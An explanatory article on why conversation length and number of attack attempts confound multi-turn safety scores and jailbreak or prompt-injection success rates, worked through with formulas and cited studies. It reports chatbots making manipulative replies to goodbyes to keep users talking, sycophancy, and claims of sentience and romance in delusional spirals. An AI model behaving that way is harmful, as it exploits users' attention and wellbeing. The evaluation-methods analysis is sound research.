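# Conversation length as a confound in AI safety evaluation scores

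## What a conversation safety score measures, and where length enters

A safety evaluation of a chat model measures how often, or how badly, the model's replies could hurt the user or someone else. Harmful replies include help with a weapon, encouragement of self-harm, agreement with a delusion, and abuse. Most automated tests send the model one message and grade one reply. A multi-turn evaluation continues the conversation, because some failures appear only after several exchanges, and then gives the transcript a score. People use these scores to rank models. A score reflects how the model behaves, but it can also reflect the length of the conversations, which may differ between models.

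A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A conversation is one continuous exchange between a real or simulated user and a model. Some authors count every message as a turn, so a reader has to halve their figures to compare them with counts that use the definition here.

### From transcript to score

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a multi-turn test in which a language model plays a person talking to a chatbot. The simulated user had one of five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. The researchers also instructed the model to steer the chatbot towards a failure while staying in character. Each of the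 30 resulting profiles talked with each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations.

Every evaluation has a stopping rule, which determines when a conversation ends, even if nobody wrote the rule down. In SIM-VAIL, a conversation ended when the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed in a clinically relevant way, or after ten turns if that hadn't happened. The median conversation lasted eight turns.

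Other tests script the user's messages. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with images, does this but keeps the model's own replies in the history it sees. A script gives every model the same number of turns on a given case, but the user cannot react to what the model has just written. Researchers can also use recorded conversations of real people, which mostly end when the person leaves.

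A safety score also depends on the judge, the person or program that labels the outcome. In SIM-VAIL, one language model scored each turn from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of mental-health risk, and another scored the whole transcript on the same scale. The average of a conversation's turn scores correlated at 0.87 with its transcript score, so the two were closely related but not interchangeable. They may differ partly because the turn judge was given one exchange at a time and could not detect a reply that becomes worrying only in light of earlier ones.

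In many tests, the judge instead gives a single verdict on the whole conversation. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, labels each dialogue safe or unsafe, and its judge also lists the turns at fault in the unsafe ones. The *DailySafe* judge also returns one safety verdict per conversation, and is instructed that a later correction does not erase an earlier unsafe reply. One unsafe reply can therefore make the whole conversation count as unsafe, however many safe replies surround it.

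If the judge scores each turn separately, a scoring rule has to combine the scores. For a four-turn conversation with severities of 1, 1, 7 and 3, the sum is 12, the worst turn is 7 and the average is 3. All three are defensible summaries, and evaluators use different ones. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) averages the turn scores and passes a dialogue if the average clears a threshold. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit that runs several multi-turn benchmarks through one procedure, by default gives a conversation the score of its worst turn.

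The last step combines the conversation scores into a score for each model, usually by a plain average. In SIM-VAIL, the average score for concerning behaviour was 1.02 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lowest of the nine chatbots, and 3.02 for GPT-5, the second lowest. *UniDial-EvalKit* can either average the conversation scores, so that each conversation counts equally, or pool all the turns, so that a 40-turn conversation counts 40 times as much as a one-turn conversation.

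On a benchmark of instruction-following, *UniDial-EvalKit* reports scores between 55% and 100% for GPT-5.4, and between 7% and 95% for GLM-5, depending on how the scores are combined. The order of the models mostly stayed the same. However, every model answered the same fixed series of user messages, so no model had longer conversations than another, and the stable order is not evidence about comparisons in which lengths differ.

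### Rates and exposure

When each reply is labelled harmful or not, two summaries are common. The per-turn rate is the share of all replies that are harmful, and the per-conversation rate is the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply. They differ in whether they count each reply or each conversation as one opportunity for harm. They are linked by exposure, the number of turns in which a model had a chance to cause harm. Similarly, a driver who covers 20,000 kilometres a year has more chances to crash than one who covers 5,000, so a count of crashes per driver reflects distance as well as skill.

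Exposure can vary even when a test caps conversation length. SIM-VAIL's 810 conversations could each run for ten turns, but some ended early, so they totalled 6,329 turns instead of 8,100. Weilnhammer and colleagues continued the shortened conversations to ten turns and found a negligible effect on the results, though this finding applies only to their test. *CompanionSafe* deals with exposure more directly. It generates all 1,300 of its dialogues afresh at one, three, five and seven turns and reports the share of unsafe dialogues separately for each length.

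### How long real conversations are

Ordinary chatbot conversations are short, with a few very long exceptions. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest recent comparison, using 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public through a share link. It compares these with two older collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to logging in exchange for free access, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models on one public website.

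| Conversations | Mean turns | Median turns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, shared links | 5.28 | 2 |
| Gemini, shared links | 4.92 | 1 |
| Claude, shared links | 4.49 | 2 |
| Grok, shared links | 3.69 | 1 |
| Perplexity, shared links | 1.41 | 1 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 2.02 | 1 |
| WildChat | 1.61 | 1 |

The gap between the mean and median shows that the distribution of conversation lengths is skewed, and some of the shared conversations run to hundreds of turns. At least half of the Gemini conversations have a single turn, and the shorter half contributes only about a tenth of all Gemini turns. Pooling turns therefore gives a per-turn rate for Gemini that mostly reflects its longer conversations.

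None of these collections is a random sample of chatbot use, and the figures depend on the counting method. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) uses English-language parts of the shared-link data and WildChat, but counts only replies that the user answered with another message. This excludes single-turn conversations. In the rest, Gemini conversations have a mean of 11.2 such replies and a median of 3, while WildChat conversations have a mean of 3.3 and a median of 2. A full count would normally be one turn higher, since the final reply goes unanswered.

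In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what people were thinking while they chatted, and asked 1,058 recruited participants to work on tasks they chose themselves in ten-minute windows. The median conversation had 4 turns, whereas over 60% of WildChat conversations and 67% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M had only one turn, counted the same way.

Conversation length also varies with subject. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) studied 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia. Conversations about tutoring and those about health and self-care both averaged 3.13 turns, compared with 1.35 for translation and 1.05 for greetings and small talk. Health advice, where a bad reply can do serious harm, is among the subjects with the longest conversations.

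Simulated users do not reproduce this pattern by themselves. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares customer-service traffic with simulated conversations for the same versions of a chatbot. The real conversations had a median of three user turns and a 95th percentile of ten, and 24.3% had only one. The simulated ones had a median of six and a hard limit of eight, which a quarter of them reached. A safety score from such a simulation would be based on conversations that are typically twice as long as real ones, but would include none longer than eight turns.

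### Two models, two answers

Suppose model A gives a harmful reply in 2% of its turns, and its conversations last 5 turns. Model B gives one in 1% of its turns, and its conversations last 20 turns. Which model is safer?

Whether A or B is safer depends on whether safety is measured per reply or per conversation. B is safer per reply, because its rate of harmful replies is half that of A. It is less obvious which is safer per conversation, because B has four times as many turns in which something can go wrong.

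Recorded data can show the same kind of reversal. Yan and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that flags toxic text, over the shared conversations. It flagged 2.9% of ChatGPT's replies and 3.1% of Claude's, so ChatGPT did slightly better. Counting the same flags by conversation reverses the order, with a flagged reply in 6.0% of ChatGPT's conversations and 5.2% of Claude's. The ChatGPT conversations were longer on average, which gave them more chances to contain one. These figures are a poor basis for choosing a chatbot. There were only 946 Claude conversations, of which about 49 had a flagged reply, and gaps this small could be due to chance. Toxic wording is also a poor measure of harm.

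### What "confound" means here

Saying that length confounds a safety comparison can mean either of two things. In the loose sense, a score is confounded when it varies with something other than the behaviour readers take it to measure. *UniDial-EvalKit* uses the word this way for tests of memory tools, which are programs that store and retrieve earlier parts of a conversation for a model. These tools often come with their own instructions for writing the final answer. When the testers replaced one tool's instructions with standard ones, its score with Qwen-3.6-27B on a personalisation test rose from 22.58% to 74.36%. The old score had appeared to measure memory, but much of it reflected the instructions. Conversation length can distort a safety score in the same way.

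In causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect, a confounder in the strict sense is a common cause of the two things being compared, here the model a person used and the harm that followed. The user's purpose is a good candidate. It affects the choice of model, as Yan and colleagues classed 63.3% of requests to Perplexity as seeking information, against 34.2% of those to ChatGPT. It probably also affects harm, since the chatbots in SIM-VAIL behaved more concerningly with some simulated aims than with others. Weilnhammer and colleagues removed this confounder by testing all nine chatbots with the same 30 profiles, a control that recorded conversations lack.

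Length usually fails the strict test because a conversation's final length is determined after the person chooses a chatbot, so it cannot have caused that choice. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how requests develop over a conversation, describes depth as "an observed outcome, not an assigned treatment". That outcome depends partly on the model and partly on circumstances that have little to do with safety, such as slow servers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *Worth the Wait?* that a slower first exchange made people less likely to ask a second question. However, someone who plans a long evening of role-play may pick a model because it suits long sessions. The intended length then comes before the choice and can influence both the model and the harm.

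The effect of correcting for length depends on whether the model helped to produce that length. If B's conversations last 20 turns because B sits inside a tutoring product, length is a confounder. Comparing models over equal numbers of turns then removes an influence that B isn't responsible for and brings the result closer to the effect of the model itself. But if B flatters people into staying for 20 turns, B caused the extra exposure, and the same correction leaves out part of the harm that comes from using B.

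## How sums, worst-case scores and averages change with length

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply with the same probability p at every turn, regardless of whether its earlier replies were harmful. Real conversations often break both assumptions, but this simple case isolates the effect of length. Because the model behaves the same way at turn 40 as at turn 1, any change in its score comes from the number of turns and the scoring rule.

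### Sums

If the mean turn score is m, the expected sum over n turns is n × m. When harmful replies score 1 and all others score 0, m equals p, the per-turn rate of harmful replies, and the sum is the number of harmful replies. Model A, with a rate of 2% and 5 turns per conversation, averages 0.1 harmful replies per conversation. Model B, with a rate of 1% and 20 turns, averages 0.2. B's average sum is twice A's, even though its per-turn rate is half as high, because its conversations are four times as long.

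Many severity scales start at 1 instead of 0, so even harmless turns increase the sum. On a scale of 1 to 5, ten harmless turns add up to 10, while four harmless turns and one of the highest severity add up to 9. Subtracting 1 from every turn score makes harmless turns count as 0, but the sum still grows with length for any model that does some harm.

A total can also reflect conversation length when it isn't meant to count turns. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) ran 7,525 multi-turn attacks on four models and tried to predict which would succeed from how far each message moved in content from the one before. An attack ended when it succeeded or after eight turns, and successful attacks lasted 3.3 turns on average. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, which is the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure (0.5 is guessing). Withholding the number of turns made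 almost no difference, because the sum of these distances carried the same information.

When Ozmen and Majumdar used only the first six turns of each conversation, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Some of that fall may reflect a change in the sample, because the share of successful attacks also dropped, from 69.6% to 21.9%. Harmful conversations in these data were shorter because a conversation ended when the attack succeeded. Length can therefore raise or lower the totals of harmful conversations relative to harmless ones, depending on the stopping rule.

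In the version of the CoSafe dataset used in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), all 750 risky sessions had three turns and all 1,050 harmless ones had one, so turn count alone separated them perfectly. The paper recommends reporting how well length alone separates the two groups alongside any more elaborate score. This takes little work and would show when a summed score measures little besides length.

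### At least one harmful reply

If each reply in a conversation is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, then all n replies are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one harmful reply is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

This gives 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6% of conversations, for A and 1 − 0.99^20, or 18.2%, for B. B is safer per reply, but its conversations are nearly twice as likely as A's to contain harm.

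| Turns | Model A (2% per turn) | Model B (1% per turn) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 18.2% |

At any equal length B does better, and it takes about ten turns to reach the risk that A reaches in five. Because the formula always rises with p, two models with constant rates keep the same ranking at any equal length, so the reversal comes entirely from the difference in lengths.

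For short conversations, the risk of at least one harmful reply is close to n × p, the number of turns times the rate per turn. The risk rises more slowly as conversations get longer, because a conversation that already contains a harmful reply cannot count twice. At a rate of 1% per turn, 90 turns give a risk of about 60%, while n × p would give 90%.

Because of this flattening, the mean length is not enough to calculate the share of conversations with harm. Suppose that B's conversations still average 20 turns, but nine in ten have a single turn and the tenth has 191. The expected number of harmful replies per conversation remains 0.2, but the share of conversations with harm falls to 9.4%, slightly below A's 9.6%, because B's harmful replies are concentrated in the few very long conversations. The lengths of recorded chatbot conversations are skewed in this way, so using the mean in the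 formula can produce even the wrong ranking.

### The worst turn

When the judge gives each turn a severity score, the same reasoning applies to the worst turn's score. The worst turn scores below x only if every turn does, so if F(x) is the probability that one turn scores below x, the chance that the worst of n turns scores x or higher is 1 − F(x)^n.

In this example, each turn has an independent severity score from 1 to 5, with probabilities 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.009 and 0.001. The chance that a turn scores below 2 is 0.90, below 3 is 0.96, below 4 is 0.99 and below 5 is 0.999. The expected worst score is 1 plus the chances that the worst turn reaches 2, 3, 4 and 5. For five turns, this is 1 + 0.4095 + 0.1846 + 0.0490 + 0.0050, or about 1.65.

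| Turns | Expected sum | Expected worst turn | Chance that the worst turn is 4 or 5 | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.15 | 1.0% | 1.15 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 1.65 | 4.9% | 1.15 |
| 20 | 23.0 | 2.64 | 18.2% | 1.15 |
| 100 | 115.1 | 3.71 | 63.4% | 1.15 |

Every row describes the same model, but a reader who saw worst-turn scores of 1.65 and 2.64 for two differently named chatbots would probably conclude that one was much more dangerous. The worst-turn score grows more slowly than the sum and can never exceed 5, but readers still need to account for the number of turns at every length.

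In 2020 the Allen Institute for AI introduced "expected maximum toxicity", the worst toxicity score to expect across a given number of samples from a text generator. This score has no definite meaning without the number of samples, and neither does a worst-turn score without the number of turns.

The formula also works for a whole deployment, with queries in place of turns. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used it to predict how risky the worst of n new queries would be. They estimated the distribution of risk from a random 30% of 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests, and reliably predicted the worst case in the other 70%. Because both parts came from the same collection, this tested the arithmetic more than whether the predictions would hold for real users' queries.

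### Averages and dilution

An average divides the sum by n. The expected sum is n × m, so the expected average is m at every length, as the last column of the table shows. When the rate of harmful replies is constant, longer conversations don't lower the expected average, because the extra turns have the same expected proportion of harmful replies as the earlier ones.

Extra turns dilute the average when the harm is confined to a single episode. For example, a user might ask one dangerous question, get a reply of severity 8, and spend the rest of the conversation on homework. If harmless turns score 0, the average is 2.0 over 4 turns but 0.2 over 40, even though the harmful reply is the same. If such replies instead occurred once every four turns, the longer conversation would contain ten of them and its average would also be 2.0.

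Length also affects the average when an evaluator looks only at conversations that contain harm. Among A's five-turn conversations with at least one harmful reply, an average of 20.8% of the replies are harmful. If A's conversations had 20 turns, the figure would be 6.0%, even though A's rate would still be 2%. This happens because every selected conversation has at least one harmful reply, and one reply is a larger share of five turns than of 20.

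Length does change how much the averages vary. The standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of turns, so averages over 20 turns vary half as much as averages over 5. This matters when an evaluator applies a threshold. With the severities above, an evaluator who calls a conversation unsafe if its average is 2 or more would flag 10% of one-turn conversations, about 1% of five-turn conversations, and fewer than one in 100,000 20-turn conversations.

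Comparing a conversation's average score with a threshold makes the pass rate depend on length, even though the expected average does not. Longer conversations make a model pass more often if its true mean is on the safe side of the threshold, and fail more often if it is on the unsafe side. The threshold can thus exaggerate a tiny difference between two models, and it can also hide occasional severe replies.

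In *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) considers it a fault that averages stay stable as a conversation grows. Corll studies a security filter that scores user messages for signs of an attack, rather than the harm in a model's replies, but the same arithmetic applies. If every turn scores 0.5, any weighted average is 0.5 after one turn or 20, so it never reaches a threshold of 0.7. Five of nine hand-written attacks had a suspicious phrase in every user message and still scored only 0.3 to 0.5.

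Corll's replacement starts with the highest turn score and adds a bonus of at most 0.45, based on the share of turns that look suspicious, with further bonuses for variety and escalation. A conversation of four turns that each score 0.5 now scores 0.95, and so does one of forty such turns, because the bonus depends on the share of suspicious turns, not their number. The replacement reduces the problem of persistent mild attacks, but it doesn't make conversations of different lengths comparable, because the highest turn score still tends to rise with length.

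### Pooling turns or averaging conversations

An evaluator with many conversations has to choose whether to average over turns or over conversations. Suppose one conversation has 50 turns and 10 harmful replies, while nine others have 5 turns each and no harmful replies. Pooling the turns gives 10 harmful replies in 95 turns, or 10.5%. Calculating a rate for each conversation first gives one rate of 20% and nine of 0%, which average 2%.

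*Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, uses the pooled form for attack success and notes that the two averages differ when the numbers of attempts differ. Unequal numbers are necessary for a gap, but they are not sufficient. The exact relation is:

pooled rate = average conversation rate + covariance of length and rate ÷ mean length

The covariance measures how much rates tend to rise with conversation length. Here it is 0.81 and the mean length is 9.5 turns, so the second term adds 8.5 percentage points to the 2%. If long and short conversations had the same rate, the term would be zero and both methods would give the same answer.

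A stopping rule can by itself create such a relation between length and harm rate. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving a harmful reply on every turn, and each test conversation ends at the first harmful reply or after ten turns. In a large sample, pooling the turns still gives 10%. Averaging the conversation rates gives about 23.5%, because a conversation that fails on its first turn gets a rate of 100% and one that fails on its second gets 50%. Shorter conversations have higher rates here, so the covariance is negative and pooling gives the lower figure. An evaluator who switches from pooling to conversation averages could more than double the model's apparent harm rate using the same labels.

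### Scoring only the last turn

Some tests grade only the final reply, so longer conversations bring no additional chances to fail. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), an example from outside safety, puts a factual yes-or-no question at the end of conversations with 1, 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns and checks whether the model answers correctly. If each reply has the same probability p of failing, the expected failure rate is p at every length, and a difference between lengths is evidence that the earlier turns affected the last reply.

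Final-turn scoring misses any harm before the last turn. The score also rises with conversation length if a harmful reply ends the conversation, because the last turn is then harmful whenever any turn is. In that case it follows 1 − (1 − p)^n, like the per-conversation rate. *SaFeR-Steer* reports final-turn failures alongside the share of dialogues with any unsafe turn, the average worst-turn score and the share of dialogues that remain safe through turn 8, which at least lets readers check whether the results depend on a single scoring rule.

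### One try and many tries

Research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model fulfil requests it should refuse, has the same problem with the number of attempts instead of the number of turns. Its usual measure, the attack success rate, is normally the share of harmful requests that an attacker gets the model to fulfil, rather than the share of attempts that succeed. Attackers may have one try per request or hundreds.

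Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates are invalid because they compare different estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity a score is meant to estimate. For example, if one try at a given request succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A larger sample would estimate each of these probabilities more precisely, but it wouldn't make them equal.

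Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one. Even with thousands of patients and a statistically significant difference, nobody could conclude that the new treatment is better, because its patients had less time in which to die. Comparing a per-conversation rate over 5 turns with one over 20 turns has the same flaw, which is harder to spot because both rates have the same name.

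Chouldechova and colleagues found a real example in a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023. The first attack sampled 8 replies under each of 49 settings for the model's randomness and kept the most promising of the 392. The second took 500 steps to improve a string of text added to the request, then sampled only one reply. The reported success rates were 89% for the first attack and 31% for the second. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so much of the gap could come from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would count the second attack as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps succeeded.

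To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition, they also sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% for most settings and changed only at the highest (most random) temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as randomness increased. More randomness raised many requests from almost no chance of success to a small one and lowered the chance for others, so the average hardly changed. Over 49 tries, many of the small chances produced at least one success.

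In a further test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, without a jailbreak and at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on this model, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these numbers are only roughly comparable. The 83% is also a poor estimate of danger because many of the requests were fairly innocent. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities and found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy.

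The models in these experiments are old, and their success rates are no guide to current systems, but the arithmetic still applies. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed the ranking of two attacks on another old model, Vicuna-7B, by changing the attacks' budgets. An attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies per request, against 32% for a fictional-scenario attack with one reply. When both attacks were allowed at most five replies per request, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario attack rose to 66%. The rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies was not the only change.

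Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of tries instead of choosing one number. *Cortex* describes how to do this from a single batch of attempts by calculating, for each k, the chance that a random selection of k recorded attempts contains at least one success. With one success in 50 attempts, the estimate is 2% for one try, 20% for ten and 100% for fifty. This works for independent attempts but not for the turns of one conversation, because ten turns picked at random from a chat do not form a ten-turn chat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, likewise treats single-attempt, multi-attempt and multi-turn success as three separate estimands.

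Results from more recent systems show both the growth with repetition and the limits of the simple formula. The figures below are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. They come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a VentureBeat article on Claude Opus 4.6, and Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column applies 1 − (1 − p)^K to the single-try rate.

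| Model | One try | Several tries | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |

The formula's prediction is too high in every row, probably because some attacks or targets are much easier than others, and repeating an attack that has little chance of working adds little. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models, but in every row repeated tries raised the rate to at least four times the single-try rate.

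Developers do not all publish the same quantity. VentureBeat compared safety documents and found that Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.8 gave prompt injection results at 1, 10 and 100 tries on one benchmark, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gave a single score. Comparing that score with Anthropic's 100-try figure would repeat the survival mistake.

Unequal numbers of tries still allow a firm conclusion when attackers succeed less often against the model that faced more tries. Schneier reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 tries, compared with 3.1% for a single try against GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra tries can only raise the chance of at least one success, so on that benchmark Opus 5 was more resistant at every number of tries from 1 to 15. Similarly, if B's 20-turn conversations had contained harm less often than A's 5-turn conversations, B would also have been safer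 per reply, assuming constant rates.

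## Why users talk longer with some models than with others

People talk much longer with some chatbots than with others. In the shared-link data that Biswas and Lin analysed, ChatGPT users replied to the model an average of 7.5 times per conversation, Grok users 6.2 and Perplexity users 1.6. These gaps can come from the speed of the service, what the model writes, or the people who choose it. The cause determines whether correcting for length makes a comparison fairer.

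### Waiting times and other causes unrelated to safety

Slow replies can shorten conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. The effect is hard to isolate because difficult questions draw long answers, which take longer to write, so someone who stops after a long wait may have stopped because of the question. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by studying delays caused by busy servers.

Their main data came from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and compare the answers. For each answer, they calculated how much longer it took than was typical for that model, month and amount of text. They then averaged this extra time across the model's answers to other visitors that day. A busy day slows everyone's answers, whatever they ask, so congestion works roughly like a randomly assigned delay.

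In 324,029 conversations, 23.1% of visitors asked a second question, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. An estimate based only on congestion was similar, at 1.4 points, but its 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 2.7. Most of the loss came from very long waits. In the slowest tenth of conversations, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth.

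Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on 4,378,514 ChatGPT replies from WildChat, comparing models that people used in the same hour. Users sent another message after 39.2% of replies, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about one percentage point. But for GPT-4-class models, the effect estimated from congestion was indistinguishable from zero. Congestion can also slow the website itself, and users may stop because they got the answer they wanted.

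Slow answers shorten conversations too little to explain large differences in length. Among compar:IA visitors who had already asked a second question, 51.2% continued after each later answer, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about 2.6 percentage points. At these rates, a model that takes twice as long to answer would have conversations about 3% shorter.

The task probably matters more. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* found that about a fifth of follow-up messages added something new to the request. A model used in a product for complicated work will therefore tend to have longer conversations, however safely it behaves.

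When busy servers make users wait longer, conversations have fewer turns and the model has fewer chances to give a harmful reply. A slow service may therefore expose its users to less harm per conversation, but this isn't evidence about the content of its replies. An evaluator who wants to judge the replies can compare models over the same number of turns without losing relevant information.

### Harmful behaviour that keeps people talking

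Adjusting scores for conversation length can be a mistake if a model's harmful behaviour is what makes its conversations long. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, or 7 turns, and the longest had 5,067.

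The researchers used a language model to label messages for 28 behaviours, such as declaring romantic interest or, for the chatbot, claiming to be sentient. For each behaviour, they then fitted this regression to the individual messages:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (behaviour present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error

Raising e to the power β₁ gives the ratio of the remaining conversation length with the behaviour to the length without it. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also lasted longer after claims of sentience. The paper gives that result as "more than 50% as long", which presumably means more than 50% longer, since the coefficient was positive.

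The regression cannot show that romance and claims of sentience kept people talking. Once the fraction of a conversation completed is fixed, the number of messages remaining depends only on the total length. Halfway through, 50 messages remain in a 100-message conversation and 500 in a 1,000-message one. The result therefore mainly shows that romantic messages are concentrated in long conversations. Romance may have prolonged them, or people who talk for long enough may tend to turn to romance.

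Differences between users could also produce the pattern, because the regression doesn't control for individual users. One participant accounted for 31% of all messages. Among participants with more than one conversation, median conversation length ranged from 6 to 196 messages. Users often raised the subject of romance themselves, and after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so within the next three messages.

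Moore and colleagues recruited people who had been harmed, many through a support group, so their logs cannot be used to estimate how common these patterns are among ordinary users. Most of the messages with an identifiable model came from GPT-4o, and there was too little data to compare it with GPT-5. Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations, although they also write in their conclusion that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations.

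Experiments on companion apps provide much better evidence of cause and effect. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first tested how six apps respond when a user tries to leave. A language model playing the user exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty or hinted at something they would miss.

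| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on real people by having 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. They randomly chose the companion's reply, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. The messages in the table are the user's, so each one corresponds to about one extra turn.

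| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 15.9 seconds | 0.23 |
| Claim to need the user | 41.7 seconds | 0.93 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 43.1 seconds | 0.98 |
| Pressure to answer | 55.1 seconds | 1.46 |
| Pretended physical restraint | 63.3 seconds | 1.59 |
| Hint of something left to say | 97.8 seconds | 3.60 |

Participants were assigned replies at random, so the differences came from the replies and not from the kind of person who received them. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75.4% of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

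In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked about equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. So an app doesn't need a long relationship with a user to delay their departure, at least with this tactic.

Manipulative replies to goodbyes have a modest effect on average conversation length. Weighting the experimental results by how often the five apps used each tactic gives about 1.3 extra turns per manipulative reply. The apps replied manipulatively to 37.4% of goodbyes, which makes about half an extra turn per goodbye. In three sets of chatbot conversations that De Freitas and colleagues checked, only 11.5% to 23.2% contained a goodbye. At those rates, manipulative replies would add roughly a tenth of a turn or less to the average conversation, assuming at most one per goodbye. The increase would be larger for heavy users, who say goodbye more often, and for apps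 that repeat the tactic.

Evidence on sycophancy, the habit of affirming whatever a user thinks, is less direct. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. This is a stated preference, and preferences do not always lead to longer conversations. On compar:IA, for instance, showing a stored answer all at once made it much less likely to win a vote but had no detectable effect on whether visitors asked another question.

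Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that sycophancy could shorten some conversations. People who discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic AI were more likely to feel they had talked it through enough than people in the neutral group. Over three weeks, a separate group that used the sycophantic version became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. Sycophancy might therefore lead to more conversations without making each one longer.

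*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial that randomly varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with participants over 20 daily sessions, and measured the effect on their preferences. A similar trial that measured the number of turns would directly test whether a model's warmth makes users talk longer.

When a model's behaviour prolongs a conversation and the extra turns bring more harm, length is a mediator, which means it carries part of the model's effect. Suppose 1% of model B's replies are harmful, and its flattery extends conversations from 10 turns to 20. The chance of at least one harmful reply in a conversation then rises from 9.6% to 18.2%. Model A, with a 2% rate and 5-turn conversations, also has a 9.6% chance, so B is worse per conversation only because of the turns its flattery adds.

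Comparing the models over equal numbers of turns would leave out that disadvantage. Whether to count harm that results from engagement depends on whether the evaluator wants to judge B's replies or what happens to people who use B.

### Refusals, referrals and closed chats

Safe behaviour can also change the length of a conversation, usually by shortening it. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how often a refusal makes people leave. Because chatbot output is partly random, the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes fulfils a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent a second message in each case, adjusting for the prompt's content and its risk as rated by a moderation tool.

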